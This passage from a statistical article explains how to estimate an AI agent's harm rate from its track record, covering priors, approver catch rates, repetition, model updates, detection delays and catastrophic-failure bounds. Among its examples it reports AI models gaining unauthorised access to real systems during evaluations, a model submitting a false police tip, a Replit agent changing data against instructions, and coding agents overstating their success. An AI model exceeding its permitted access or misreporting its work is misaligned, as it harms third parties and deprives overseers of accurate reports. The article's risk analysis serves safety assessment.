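Silber and colleagues' remedy was to keep the shrinkage but add each hospital's number of patients to the model as a predictor. George and colleagues did this and found that similar patients had about 28% higher odds of dying at one hospital than at another with ten times as many patients. They also let the spread between hospitals vary with size. Small hospitals differed more from one another, which is a reason to pull their estimates less strongly towards any average. In Glance and colleagues' data, the median estimates no longer differed significantly from the actual results once the model pulled each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals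 its size. Of 93 very small hospitals that the standard method had given three stars out of five, 56 dropped to one or two.

Glance and colleagues still concluded that the standard method did not distort star ratings for hospitals with at least 25 cases, the minimum Medicare required for publication. The two methods agreed on most of those ratings, but star ratings are coarse. The table shows that the standard method also missed much of the excess mortality at hospitals with 25 to 49 operations.

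Ash and colleagues, a committee of statisticians advising Medicare, urged caution about using patient numbers. Some small hospitals are excellent, and pulling their estimates towards a poor average would be unfair. A hospital may also have few patients because its results were bad, so patient numbers can be a consequence of quality as well as a cause. And the apparent effect of patient numbers on results may come from sicker patients whose condition the records don't fully capture. The committee recommended that Medicare seriously consider other characteristics, such as the number of beds, and study patient numbers further before using them.

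These cautions apply to agents too. An operator may send fewer tasks to an agent that has already made mistakes, so a high harm rate can cause a low task count. The number of tasks planned at launch would be a safer predictor than the number completed. New deployments may also have higher harm rates than established ones for reasons unrelated to volume, such as untested settings and staff who don't yet know which requests the agent gets wrong. The billing company should check whether its ten comparison figures come from first months or later ones.

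An industry group could check whether new agents have a higher average incident rate than the population. Suppose fifty new billing agents have done 500 tasks each. One such record provides almost no information, but together they cover 25,000 tasks, in which we would expect 12.5 incidents at the population average rate. If there were 25, the newcomers' average rate would be about 1 per 1,000 tasks, and Gamma(1, 1) would be a better prior for them. The estimate for a newcomer with 500 clean tasks would then be 0.67 per 1,000 instead of 0.40. For the billing agent with 4,000 clean tasks, the estimate would rise only from 0.167 to 0.20, because its own record already outweighs the prior.

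### Letting a bad month overrule the prior

Predictors can't help if the new deployment differs from all the others in a way nobody recorded. Suppose the billing agent has ten incidents in its first month, a rate of 2.5 per 1,000. Under Gamma(1, 2), the probability of ten or more incidents is less than 2%. Yet the posterior mean is only 11/6, or 1.83, because a gamma prior always puts the posterior mean between the prior mean and the observed rate, however far apart they are.

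In *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, Schmidli and colleagues (2014) proposed adding a vague component to the prior, so that the estimate moves away from past data faster when new data contradict them. The prior becomes

(1 − w) × informed prior + w × vague prior

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the probability that the past data are irrelevant to the new case. The billing company might give 80% of the weight to Gamma(1, 2) and 20% to a vague component, Gamma(1, 0.1), which has a mean of 10 per 1,000 and counts as only 100 tasks.

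After the first month, the company updates each component separately and then adjusts the weights according to how well each predicted the count. For a shape of 1, the formula for P(y) simplifies to [b/(b + n)] × [n/(b + n)]^y. The probability of ten incidents is 0.0058 under the informed component and 0.0191 under the vague one. The new weight on the vague component is therefore

(0.2 × 0.0191) / (0.2 × 0.0191 + 0.8 × 0.0058) ≈ 45%

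| Incidents in the month | Own rate | Estimate from Gamma(1, 2) alone | Weight on the vague component | Estimate from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 2% | 0.168 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 11% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.83 | 45% | 2.22 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.50 | 97% | 5.08 |

The mixture has almost no downside for the company if the agent has no incidents that month. If there are many incidents, the estimate is based mostly on the agent's own record rather than on the other deployments.

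A vague component that is too wide has little effect on the estimate, even when the data conflict with the informed component. With Gamma(1, 0.001) in place of Gamma(1, 0.1), ten incidents would leave only 1% of the weight on the vague component, and the estimate would be 1.84, about the same as without it. A component that spreads its probability over absurdly high rates gives very little to any particular count, so the informed component can give the observed count a higher probability even when it predicts that count poorly. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that the problem arises when analysts widen the vague component without changing its weight, and that they can avoid it by choosing the width and weight together. In the simulations in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical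 trials* (2024), a vague component worth one observation adapted to conflicting data faster than a much wider one.

The mixture also gives a poor estimate before any data arrive. Its mean is then 2.4 per 1,000, almost five times the population average, because a component with a mean of 10 per 1,000 has a fifth of the weight. A company that needs a budget figure before launch should use the informed component alone.

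A mixture handles an agent that is unlike the others from the start. If an agent's earlier record no longer applies, for example after a model update, the company needs to discount that record instead, as the next section explains.

### Stating the prior in advance

An organisation that wants to give its agent more autonomy has a reason to choose a favourable prior. Drug companies have a similar incentive, and in January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products. The agency's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), includes "borrowing" data from earlier trials as an example of what the guidance covers. According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies must justify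 how they use the earlier data and show that this won't bias the results.

Ji (2026) adds in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies should set explicit criteria for success and calculate beforehand how often the design would lead to a wrong decision. The billing company can do this for a rule such as treating the agent as low-risk if its estimated rate after one month is below 0.2 per 1,000. Under the Gamma(1, 2) prior, the agent passes only if the month has no incidents. An agent with a true rate of 1 per 1,000 would pass 2% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5 would pass 14% of the time. But an agent with a rate of 0.1 would fail a third of the time, so the company may prefer to wait for a second month before rejecting it.

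Gelman and colleagues suggest that anyone doing a Bayesian analysis should state the prior clearly and show readers how much it affects the result. For the billing agent's clean month, a short table is enough.

| Prior | Estimate per 1,000 tasks | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 2), from the ten deployments | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| Nine possible populations | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Gamma(1, 1), if newcomers are twice as bad | 0.20 | 0.60 |
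| Mixture with 20% on Gamma(1, 0.1) | 0.168 | 0.50 |

One double charge during the month would have doubled the estimate under Gamma(1, 2), a larger change than the choice among these priors makes.

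## Checking how much the track record is worth

The calculations so far used the billing agent's first-month record of 4,000 tasks without an incident, and made no adjustments to it. That record is weaker evidence if a person was preventing harm, if many tasks were nearly identical, if the agent has changed since, or if incidents went unnoticed. The company should check for all four problems before it puts the task count into a formula. Supervision affects which harm rate the record measures, and the other three mean the record should count as fewer tasks.

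### Supervision

Bouke's formula multiplies the rate of harmful attempts by the share that get through. If a is that rate and c is the approvers' catch rate, the share of harmful attempts that they stop, then

supervised harm rate = a × (1 − c)

Without approval, c is zero and the harm rate is a. With approval, a month without incidents could come from a reckless agent with careful approvers or a safe agent with careless ones.

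The six rejected actions are better evidence about a. Their rate of 1.5 per 1,000 is nine times the supervised estimate of 0.167. Six is a small count, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.55 to 3.3 per 1,000, but its lower end is still above 0.50, the upper bound on the supervised rate.

The figure of 1.5 per 1,000 is right only if the approvers caught every harmful attempt. They caught all six that the company knows about, but approvers who catch just 61% of harmful attempts would still have about a 5% chance of catching six out of six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The record therefore puts only a 61% lower bound on the catch rate, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the agent would have made about ten harmful attempts, four of which got through unnoticed, and the unsupervised rate would be about 2.5 per 1,000.

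The company can measure the catch rate by planting harmful proposals among the real ones, with payments switched off for the planted ones. If the approvers reject all 59 of 59 planted proposals, the lower bound on the catch rate rises to 95%. Re-checking a random sample of approved actions is much less efficient, because at a supervised rate of 0.167 per 1,000, a sample of 1,000 tasks would contain a missed error only about 15% of the time.

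Companies that test self-driving cars have the same problem. In California they report the miles driven and the number of disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses these reports as a case study and warns that they miss hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over. The count depends on the driver as well as the car. Similarly, if the billing company's approvers grew tired and rejected less, the agent would appear to improve.

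Approvers can also reject harmless actions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses safety monitors that can make a car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The billing company should likewise reconstruct what each rejected action would have done, using the account as it stood at the time. If two of the six would have harmed nobody, the rate of harmful attempts falls to 1 per 1,000.

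The ten comparable deployments all ran with approval, so Gamma(1, 2) is a prior for the supervised rate only. To build a prior for the unsupervised rate, the company would have to ask the ten operators how many harmful actions their approvers rejected. But the rate of attempts could change once approval ends, because an agent that an approver would have stopped at its first mistake in a multi-step task would carry on, and might correct the mistake or add to it.

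### Repetition

The Poisson model assumes that tasks are independent, but similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the agent's 4,000 tasks came from 40 templates, such as refunding a cancelled order, with 100 tasks each. An agent that handles one such refund correctly will probably handle the next 99 correctly too, so those tasks add little information. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with

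effective tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same template. A ρ of 0.05 sounds small. For rare incidents, it means that if one task from a template causes an incident, any other task from that template has about a 5% chance of causing one. At the population average, the chance for a task picked at random is 0.05%.

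With these figures the divisor is 5.95, so 4,000 tasks count as about 670. The credibility factor falls from 0.67 to 0.25, and the estimated harm rate rises from 0.167 to 0.37 per 1,000 tasks. The rule-of-three bound rises from 0.75 to 4.5 per 1,000 tasks.

This correction discounts a record with no incidents rather too heavily, because the formula is designed to match the variance of the count, not the probability of zero incidents. Under the beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, a month with no incidents and the same correlation counts as about 1,400 tasks, which makes the estimate 0.29.

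Under either method, more of the same work adds less and less evidence. A clean year on the same 40 templates, or 48,000 tasks, would count as about 790 tasks by the formula and 3,200 under the beta-binomial model. A second clean month on 40 new templates would add as much evidence as the first. An organisation can therefore learn about its agent faster by varying the tasks it assigns.

The company can't estimate ρ from a month without incidents, but it can check which templates produced the near misses. If tasks were independent, the six rejected actions would come from six different templates about two-thirds of the time. Three or more would come from a single template by chance about 1% of the time, so that result would be a strong sign of clustering.

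The ten comparable deployments provide another check. If their work was equally repetitive, a divisor of 5.95 would give their counts a variance of about 12, but their actual variance was 6. So 0.05 may be too high for this kind of work, although ten counts are too few to be sure. Any clustering in those deployments would also move the company's estimate further towards 0.5, as in the earlier credibility calculation.

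Salako and Muhammad examined how much it matters if independence is only probably true. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst states a few beliefs about the failure rate instead of a full prior, then calculates the least favourable conclusion that fits them. Their example was software with a clean record and a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. Confidence in the claim was highest when they assumed independence. When they allowed some doubt, confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero as the clean run grew longer. Software with a high failure rate can also have a very long clean run if conditions stay easy.

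This is a worst case, and few people would trust an agent less after a longer clean record. But even a long record may cover only easy conditions. If the billing agent's first year includes no price change, its record is little evidence of how it will handle one.

### Deployments that share a model

Failures can be correlated between deployments as well as within one. A model that misreads a date format will probably misread it for every company that uses the model. Most deployments run on models from the same three providers.

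Suppose the ten comparable deployments all run on one model, which the billing company doesn't use, and that sharing it gives their true harm rates a correlation of 0.3. By the same formula, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7 independent deployments. The standard error of their average rises from 0.19 to 0.32 per 1,000, so the company should use a wider prior.

If the billing agent runs on the same model as the other ten, the shared faults apply to it too, so the other ten agents' records are a better guide to its harm rate. But a fault that nothing has triggered yet will be missing from all eleven records, and one update by the provider could raise all eleven rates at once.

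When a company runs several agents on the same model, their losses are also more likely to come at the same time. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of a very bad month. If they are independent, all ten will almost never have one at once, but if a single shared fault causes every bad month, all ten will have one together 5% of the time. The expected number of bad months is the same in both cases, but the company needs much larger reserves in the second.

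### Changes to the agent

A new model, prompt or tool can suddenly change the harm rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, accepts that models with a constant event rate may apply to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but few agents stay unchanged for long.

A new model can change the harm rate substantially. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results from a simulated replica of a cybersecurity test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had caused real harm. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation applies to the real world, but in this test, Mythos 5's record would have been a poor guide to how often the newer models caused harm.

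The company doesn't have to choose between keeping its old record and throwing it away. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior in 2000 as a way to give old data partial weight. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), which describes a software package for clinical trials, defines it in terms of the likelihood L, the probability of the old data at each possible rate. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the initial prior:

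prior for the new version ∝ L(λ | old data)^w × initial prior

With w = 0 the old data have no effect, and with w = 1 they count in full. For Poisson counts, raising the likelihood to the power w multiplies both the old incidents and the old tasks by w. With w = 0.5, the billing agent's 4,000 clean tasks count as 2,000. The prior for the new version is then Gamma(1, 4), with a mean of 0.25 incidents per 1,000 tasks and a 95% upper bound of 0.75.

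| Weight on the old record | Tasks it counts as | Estimate at the update, per 1,000 | Estimate after 4,000 clean tasks on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.167 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

The choice of weight changes the estimate by a factor of three on the day of the update, but by a factor of less than two after a month.

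How to choose the weight has remained an open question since Ibrahim and Chen introduced the method, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), which proposes an answer. One popular approach is to estimate the weight from the data. *From priors to performance* (2026), a review of ways to borrow from historical data, describes the normalized power prior, which does this by giving the weight a probability distribution and updating it as new data arrive.

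*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows the drawback with an example in which an old and a new study had almost identical results, with log risk ratios of 0.16 and 0.15 and the same standard error. The method pooled the two studies about as much as it can, but still not fully.

The company would learn very little about the weight from the billing agent's counts. Suppose it starts by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. If the new version also handles 4,000 tasks in a month without an incident, the average weight rises only to 0.54. If it has five incidents, the average falls to 0.34. With so few incidents, the company will have to choose the weight by judgement, and it should do so before it sees the new version's results.

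The weight should depend on what changed. A small edit to the prompt might justify a weight close to 1, and a new model in the same family perhaps a half, though nobody has measured what these weights should be. A new tool makes harms possible that the old agent had no opportunity to cause. If the company lets the agent close accounts for the first time, the old record should get no weight for wrongly closed accounts, but may still keep most of its weight for double charges. If the agent has been through several versions, each version's record can have its own weight, as *BayesPPDSurv* allows for separate historical datasets.

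Research on autonomous vehicles suggests that old evidence may deserve less weight than people expect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven safely through the winter and is about to drive through the summer in the same city. In the example, an analyst is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident for each season that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The analyst wants to support the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

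They also used conservative Bayesian inference. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the analyst can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to about 89.9%. That is the same increase that about 120 summer scenarios would give, so each winter scenario has a weight of about 0.12. The gain levels off as more winter scenarios are added, so even a very long winter record can't make up for a short summer one.

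The weight is low partly because it is based on the worst case. The example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also changes only the driving conditions. They count software updates as changes of context too, but leave them for future work. A new model is arguably a bigger change than a new season, since it may fail in ways the old one never did. At a weight of 0.12, the billing agent's old record would count as 480 tasks, and the estimate after an update would be 0.40 per 1,000.

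The company can make these corrections only if it knows which version did which tasks. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that help to improve themselves, recommends keeping records for each generation that link its version to the conditions, interventions and outcomes behind its safety assessment. Public data on robotaxis don't meet this standard. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found 648 crashes across three software versions in a US regulator's file, which contains no mileage. It took mileage from the operator's published milestones, but those are totals, which aren't enough to calculate a crash rate for each version. The billing company can avoid this problem by recording the model, prompt and tool versions with every task, including those that go well.

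### Detection and delay

A company can only count the incidents it finds out about, so

observed rate = true rate × chance of detection

Some incidents also take time to come to light. Insurers call these "incurred but not reported" and set aside money for them. The company can correct for both problems by multiplying the number of tasks by the chance that it would have heard of an incident by now.

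Suppose the company eventually learns of 80% of its incidents, because some customers never notice a wrong charge. Suppose also that reports arrive at any time up to 30 days after the incident, as customers read their statements. If incidents are spread evenly over a 30-day month, only half of the reports will have arrived by its last day. The 4,000 tasks then count as 4,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1,600, and the estimate is 0.28 per 1,000 instead of 0.167. If the company waits another 30 days and still hears of no incident from that month, the same tasks count as 3,200 and the estimate falls to 0.19.

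The comparison figures need the same correction. If the ten operators also missed a fifth of their incidents, the true population average is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 per 1,000.

Real delays can be much longer than 30 days. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). A count of Anthropic's known events at the end of August would have missed it.

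The tip was a near miss because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter prevented the harm, but it also meant that no detective complained. Two days after Anthropic told the police, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed sensitive forms submitted on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action and described the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

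A log can also record a failure without recording its type. Salako and Muhammad studied this for a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. As long as the monitor has had no failures, an analyst who doesn't know the types reaches the same conclusion as one who does. After a single failure, their conclusions can differ greatly. In one comparison, the analyst who knew the type needed about 10 trillion further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the analyst who didn't. Under a weaker assumption about the monitor, no number of further clean decisions was enough to regain that confidence.

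These are worst-case figures for software with extremely strict targets, and the analysis applies only between major updates. The billing company should still start recording now whether each near miss or incident was a double charge, a wrong refund or a wrong payment detail. This takes little effort, and the company may not be able to reconstruct the information after its first incident.

Several of the corrections may apply at once, and multiplying them is a rough way to combine them. Repetition cuts the 4,000 tasks to 670, and detection at the end of the month cuts those to about 270, which gives an estimate of 0.44 per 1,000. If the provider also updates the model and the company gives the old record half weight, about 130 tasks remain and the estimate is 0.47, close to the population average. Multiplying discounts the record somewhat too much, since one complaint about a batch of errors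 often leads staff to the rest. Even so, the month's record may deserve very little weight instead of the two-thirds it seemed to warrant.

### How the count changed in Anthropic's evaluations

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how much an apparent rate can depend on how you count. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reported that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to attack a simulated target. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, which gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000.

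In August, Anthropic reviewed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and used a model to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The number of incidents also depends on whether each run is counted separately, because one incident consisted of four runs against the same organisation. The two searches and two ways of counting give four different rates.

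| What is counted | First search, 141,006 runs | Wider search, about 481 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3, or 1 in 47,000 | 4, or 1 in 120 million |
| Runs involved | 6, or 1 in 23,500 | 7, or 1 in 69 million |

In the six weeks between the first announcement and the wider search, the number of known incidents rose, but the apparent rate per run fell from 1 in 23,500 to 1 in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, not because the models had become safer. The added transcripts included training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and most offered little or no opportunity for this kind of incident.

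The smaller denominator is also too broad. All four incidents came from evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The most relevant denominator is the number of runs with that misconfiguration, but both totals include other runs. Because the seven runs shared a cause, they are also much weaker evidence than seven independent events, and for some purposes they should be counted as one misconfiguration.

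Detection was slow too. Anthropic found the earliest of the first three incidents, which dated from April, on July 24. The January incident took about seven months to find. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing. The wider search found all four known incidents again, but with only four cases, the same calculation as for the approvers gives a lower bound of 47% on its chance of detecting an incident.

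None of the four figures is a harm rate for ordinary use. The models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. Estimating a rate for ordinary use requires data from ordinary use. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of them. That failure is far milder than a cyberattack and often harms nobody.

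## What a clean record can and cannot show about catastrophic failure

A catastrophic failure is so damaging or irreversible that even one is unacceptable. For the billing company, that would be losing its database, at a cost of $5 million. Neither the company's agent nor any of the ten comparable agents has ever lost a database. But even if all 4,000 of the agent's tasks counted in full, they would provide almost no evidence about a risk this small.

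### How long the company would have to wait

Suppose the company wants to show that its agent loses the database in fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 tasks. This target is not strict, because at that rate the chance of a loss within a year would still be nearly 5%, and the expected cost would be $20,000 a month, compared with $133 for double charges. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence requires about 3 million tasks without a loss, which would take 62 years at 4,000 tasks a month.

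A single month without a loss does little to help the company choose between a low rate and a higher one. The chance of such a month is 99.6% if the rate is 1 in 1,000,000 and 96.1% if it is 1 in 100,000, so a clean month favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.04.

| Clean record | Tasks | Factor favouring 1 in 1,000,000 over 1 in 100,000 | Probability of the lower rate, starting from 50% |
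|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4,000 | 1.04 | 51% |
| One year | 48,000 | 1.5 | 61% |
| Five years | 240,000 | 8.7 | 90% |
| Ten years | 480,000 | 75 | 99% |

If the databases in the ten comparable deployments were equally exposed, adding those deployments' 40,000 tasks to the first month's tasks would raise the factor to about 1.5.

The posterior after one clean month is therefore almost the same as the prior. If one manager starts 90% sure of the lower rate and another only 10% sure, a clean month moves them to 90.3% and 10.3%. They will need another kind of evidence to settle their disagreement.

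### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of 1 in a billion or less per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

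In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that nobody could establish such reliability for software by testing it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that a system can be worse than required and still be good enough to pass any test that is practical to run. Western aviation regulators responded by requiring proof of good development practice instead of statistics on design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for statistical tests as well, but mostly for systems with lower reliability targets, which protect a plant in several layers.

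The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). Strigini (2021) points out that this would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. He adds that the 1993 argument already implied this result.

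### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven almost that far. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas up to June 2026.

This is enough for most kinds of crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's own data show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its figures imply about three such crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but even the 95% upper bound on the rate, 0.029 per million miles, is about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

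The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of the five areas, so its table shows a 100% reduction for each. The table below shows how often human drivers would match that record by chance.

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from average human drivers | Chance that they would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
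| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence, and the Atlanta record is not.

Even the whole fleet's mileage is at best barely enough to show that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than the average American driver. Waymo's category combines deaths with serious injuries, so anywhere from none to all of the three crashes could have been fatal. If none were, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate. The bound would be 1.7 with one fatal crash and 2.9 with three.

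The national average may also be the wrong comparison. It includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on those urban roads, Waymo needs more miles to show that its cars are as safe.

Waymo's cars are probably much less deadly than human drivers, because a fleet that has avoided nearly all serious injuries has most likely avoided deaths too. But that conclusion depends on an assumption about how injuries and deaths are related, because there are too few deaths to estimate a death rate directly. To show from deaths alone that its cars are ten times safer than average, Waymo would need 2.75 billion miles without a death. It had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026) and now adds about 50 million a quarter, so reaching 2.75 billion would take another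 12 years.

### Using only the beliefs one can defend

Since the prior largely determines the answer, the company needs one it can defend. For ordinary incidents, it could fit a gamma distribution to the 20 incidents in the ten comparable deployments, but it has no database losses to fit one to. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that choosing a full distribution because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy adds assumptions that nobody can justify. These assumptions matter little when data are plentiful, but they can determine the result when there are no failures.

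Suppose two analysts both believe there is a 90% chance that the agent has no way of losing the database. If it does have a way, one assumes it loses the database once in 1,000,000 tasks, and the other once in 4,000. Before the agent has done any work, the first puts the chance of a loss in the next month at 0.04% and the second at 6.3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 160 even though they agree on the 90% figure, which is the only assumption either can defend.

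Conservative Bayesian inference, which the last section used for correlated failures, avoids this problem by using the worst prior that fits the stated beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea.

Suppose the company can defend just one belief: there is a 90% chance that the fault is absent, meaning that the agent cannot lose the database at all. If the fault is present, each task has some unknown chance x of triggering it. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m tasks are clean too is

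R = [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^(n+m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^n]

The numerator is the chance of n + m clean tasks, and the denominator is the chance of n clean tasks. The 0.9 appears in both because an agent without the fault never loses the database.

The company doesn't know x, so it looks for the value that makes R smallest. If x is tiny, the fault probably won't strike during the next m tasks either. If x is large, the fault would probably have struck already. The worst value lies somewhere between. To find it for m = n, write u for (1 − x)^n, which gives

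R = (0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

Setting the derivative to zero gives u² + 18u − 9 = 0, so u = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487 and R ≈ 0.974. After a clean month, the chance of another month without losing the database is therefore at least 97.4%, whatever x is. The same steps give a chance of at least 92.7% for the next ten months (m = 10n).

The worst x is about 1 in 5,600 tasks for the first question and 1 in 16,000 for the second, because the second covers a longer future, in which a rarer fault has more chance to occur. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of stated beliefs and stress that a prior is conservative only in relation to a particular claim. The company therefore has to find the most pessimistic prior separately for each question.

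### Where the 90% could come from

Most of the reassurance in these results comes from the 90%, as a change in that figure shows.

| Prior confidence that the fault is absent | Chance of a clean next month, after one clean month | Chance of ten clean months, after one clean month |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | at least 99.7% | at least 99.3% |
| 90% | at least 97.4% | at least 92.7% |
| 50% | at least 82.8% | at least 59.6% |
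| 10% | at least 48.1% | at least 15.7% |

The month's record raises the bound in the second row, which would otherwise be 90% for any future period. But the calculation depends only on the ratio of m to n, so ten clean tasks support the next ten exactly as well as 4,000 support the next 4,000. As the future period gets longer, the bound falls back towards the prior. Bishop and colleagues also argue that confidence about a future much longer than the past has to come mostly from what people knew before operation began.

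Even 97.4% still allows a 2.6% chance of losing the database next month. At $5 million per loss, that is an expected cost of about $130,000. Both figures are upper bounds, and the real risk may be far lower, but the company can't show that from the record. To lower the bound for next month to 1 in 1,000, the company would need 39 clean months, or a prior confidence of 99.6% and one clean month.

Bishop and colleagues think that confidence in a complete absence of faults can be reasonable for very simple systems, but generally not for complex ones that depend on machine learning. The billing company therefore can't base its 90% on the language model, but it could base it on the permissions around the model. If the agent's account has no right to delete or overwrite the billing tables, and the agent can't reach the backups, engineers can check a short list of settings instead of predicting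 a model's behaviour. Instructing the agent not to delete anything isn't enough, since the Replit agent reportedly made changes despite repeated instructions not to.

The company would still need a reason to choose 90% over 70% or 99%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests looking at similar systems that passed the same checks and finding what fraction proved to be free of the fault after long use. If eight out of eight did, the estimate is 90%, assuming every fraction was equally likely at the start. To be 95% sure the fraction is at least 90%, the company would need 28 out of 28. It should then lower its estimate somewhat, because some of those systems may have undiscovered faults.

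Experts have been badly wrong about the reliability of expensively verified systems. Bishop and colleagues give two examples. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

The company might instead believe that the rate is below some very low limit, rather than zero. This works only if the limit is low enough to ignore. Suppose the company is 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000,000. The worst-case calculation then uses a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000,000. That alone means a nearly 5% chance of a loss each year, and no clean record, however long, can reduce it. With a limit of 1 in a billion, that part of the risk falls to 0.005% a year, but the company needs evidence for a much stronger claim.

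### Expanding in stages

Bishop and colleagues use this kind of bound to decide how quickly to expand the use of a new system. In their method, which they call confidence bootstrapping, an organisation uses its initial confidence to justify a limited period of operation, then uses the record from that period to justify a further one if it goes well. The organisation first decides how likely it must be that the next stage passes without a catastrophe. That requirement and its prior confidence then determine how long the stage can be, as a multiple of the clean record so far.

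| Required chance of no catastrophe | Prior confidence needed for a stage as long as the record | For a stage 3 times as long | For a stage 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

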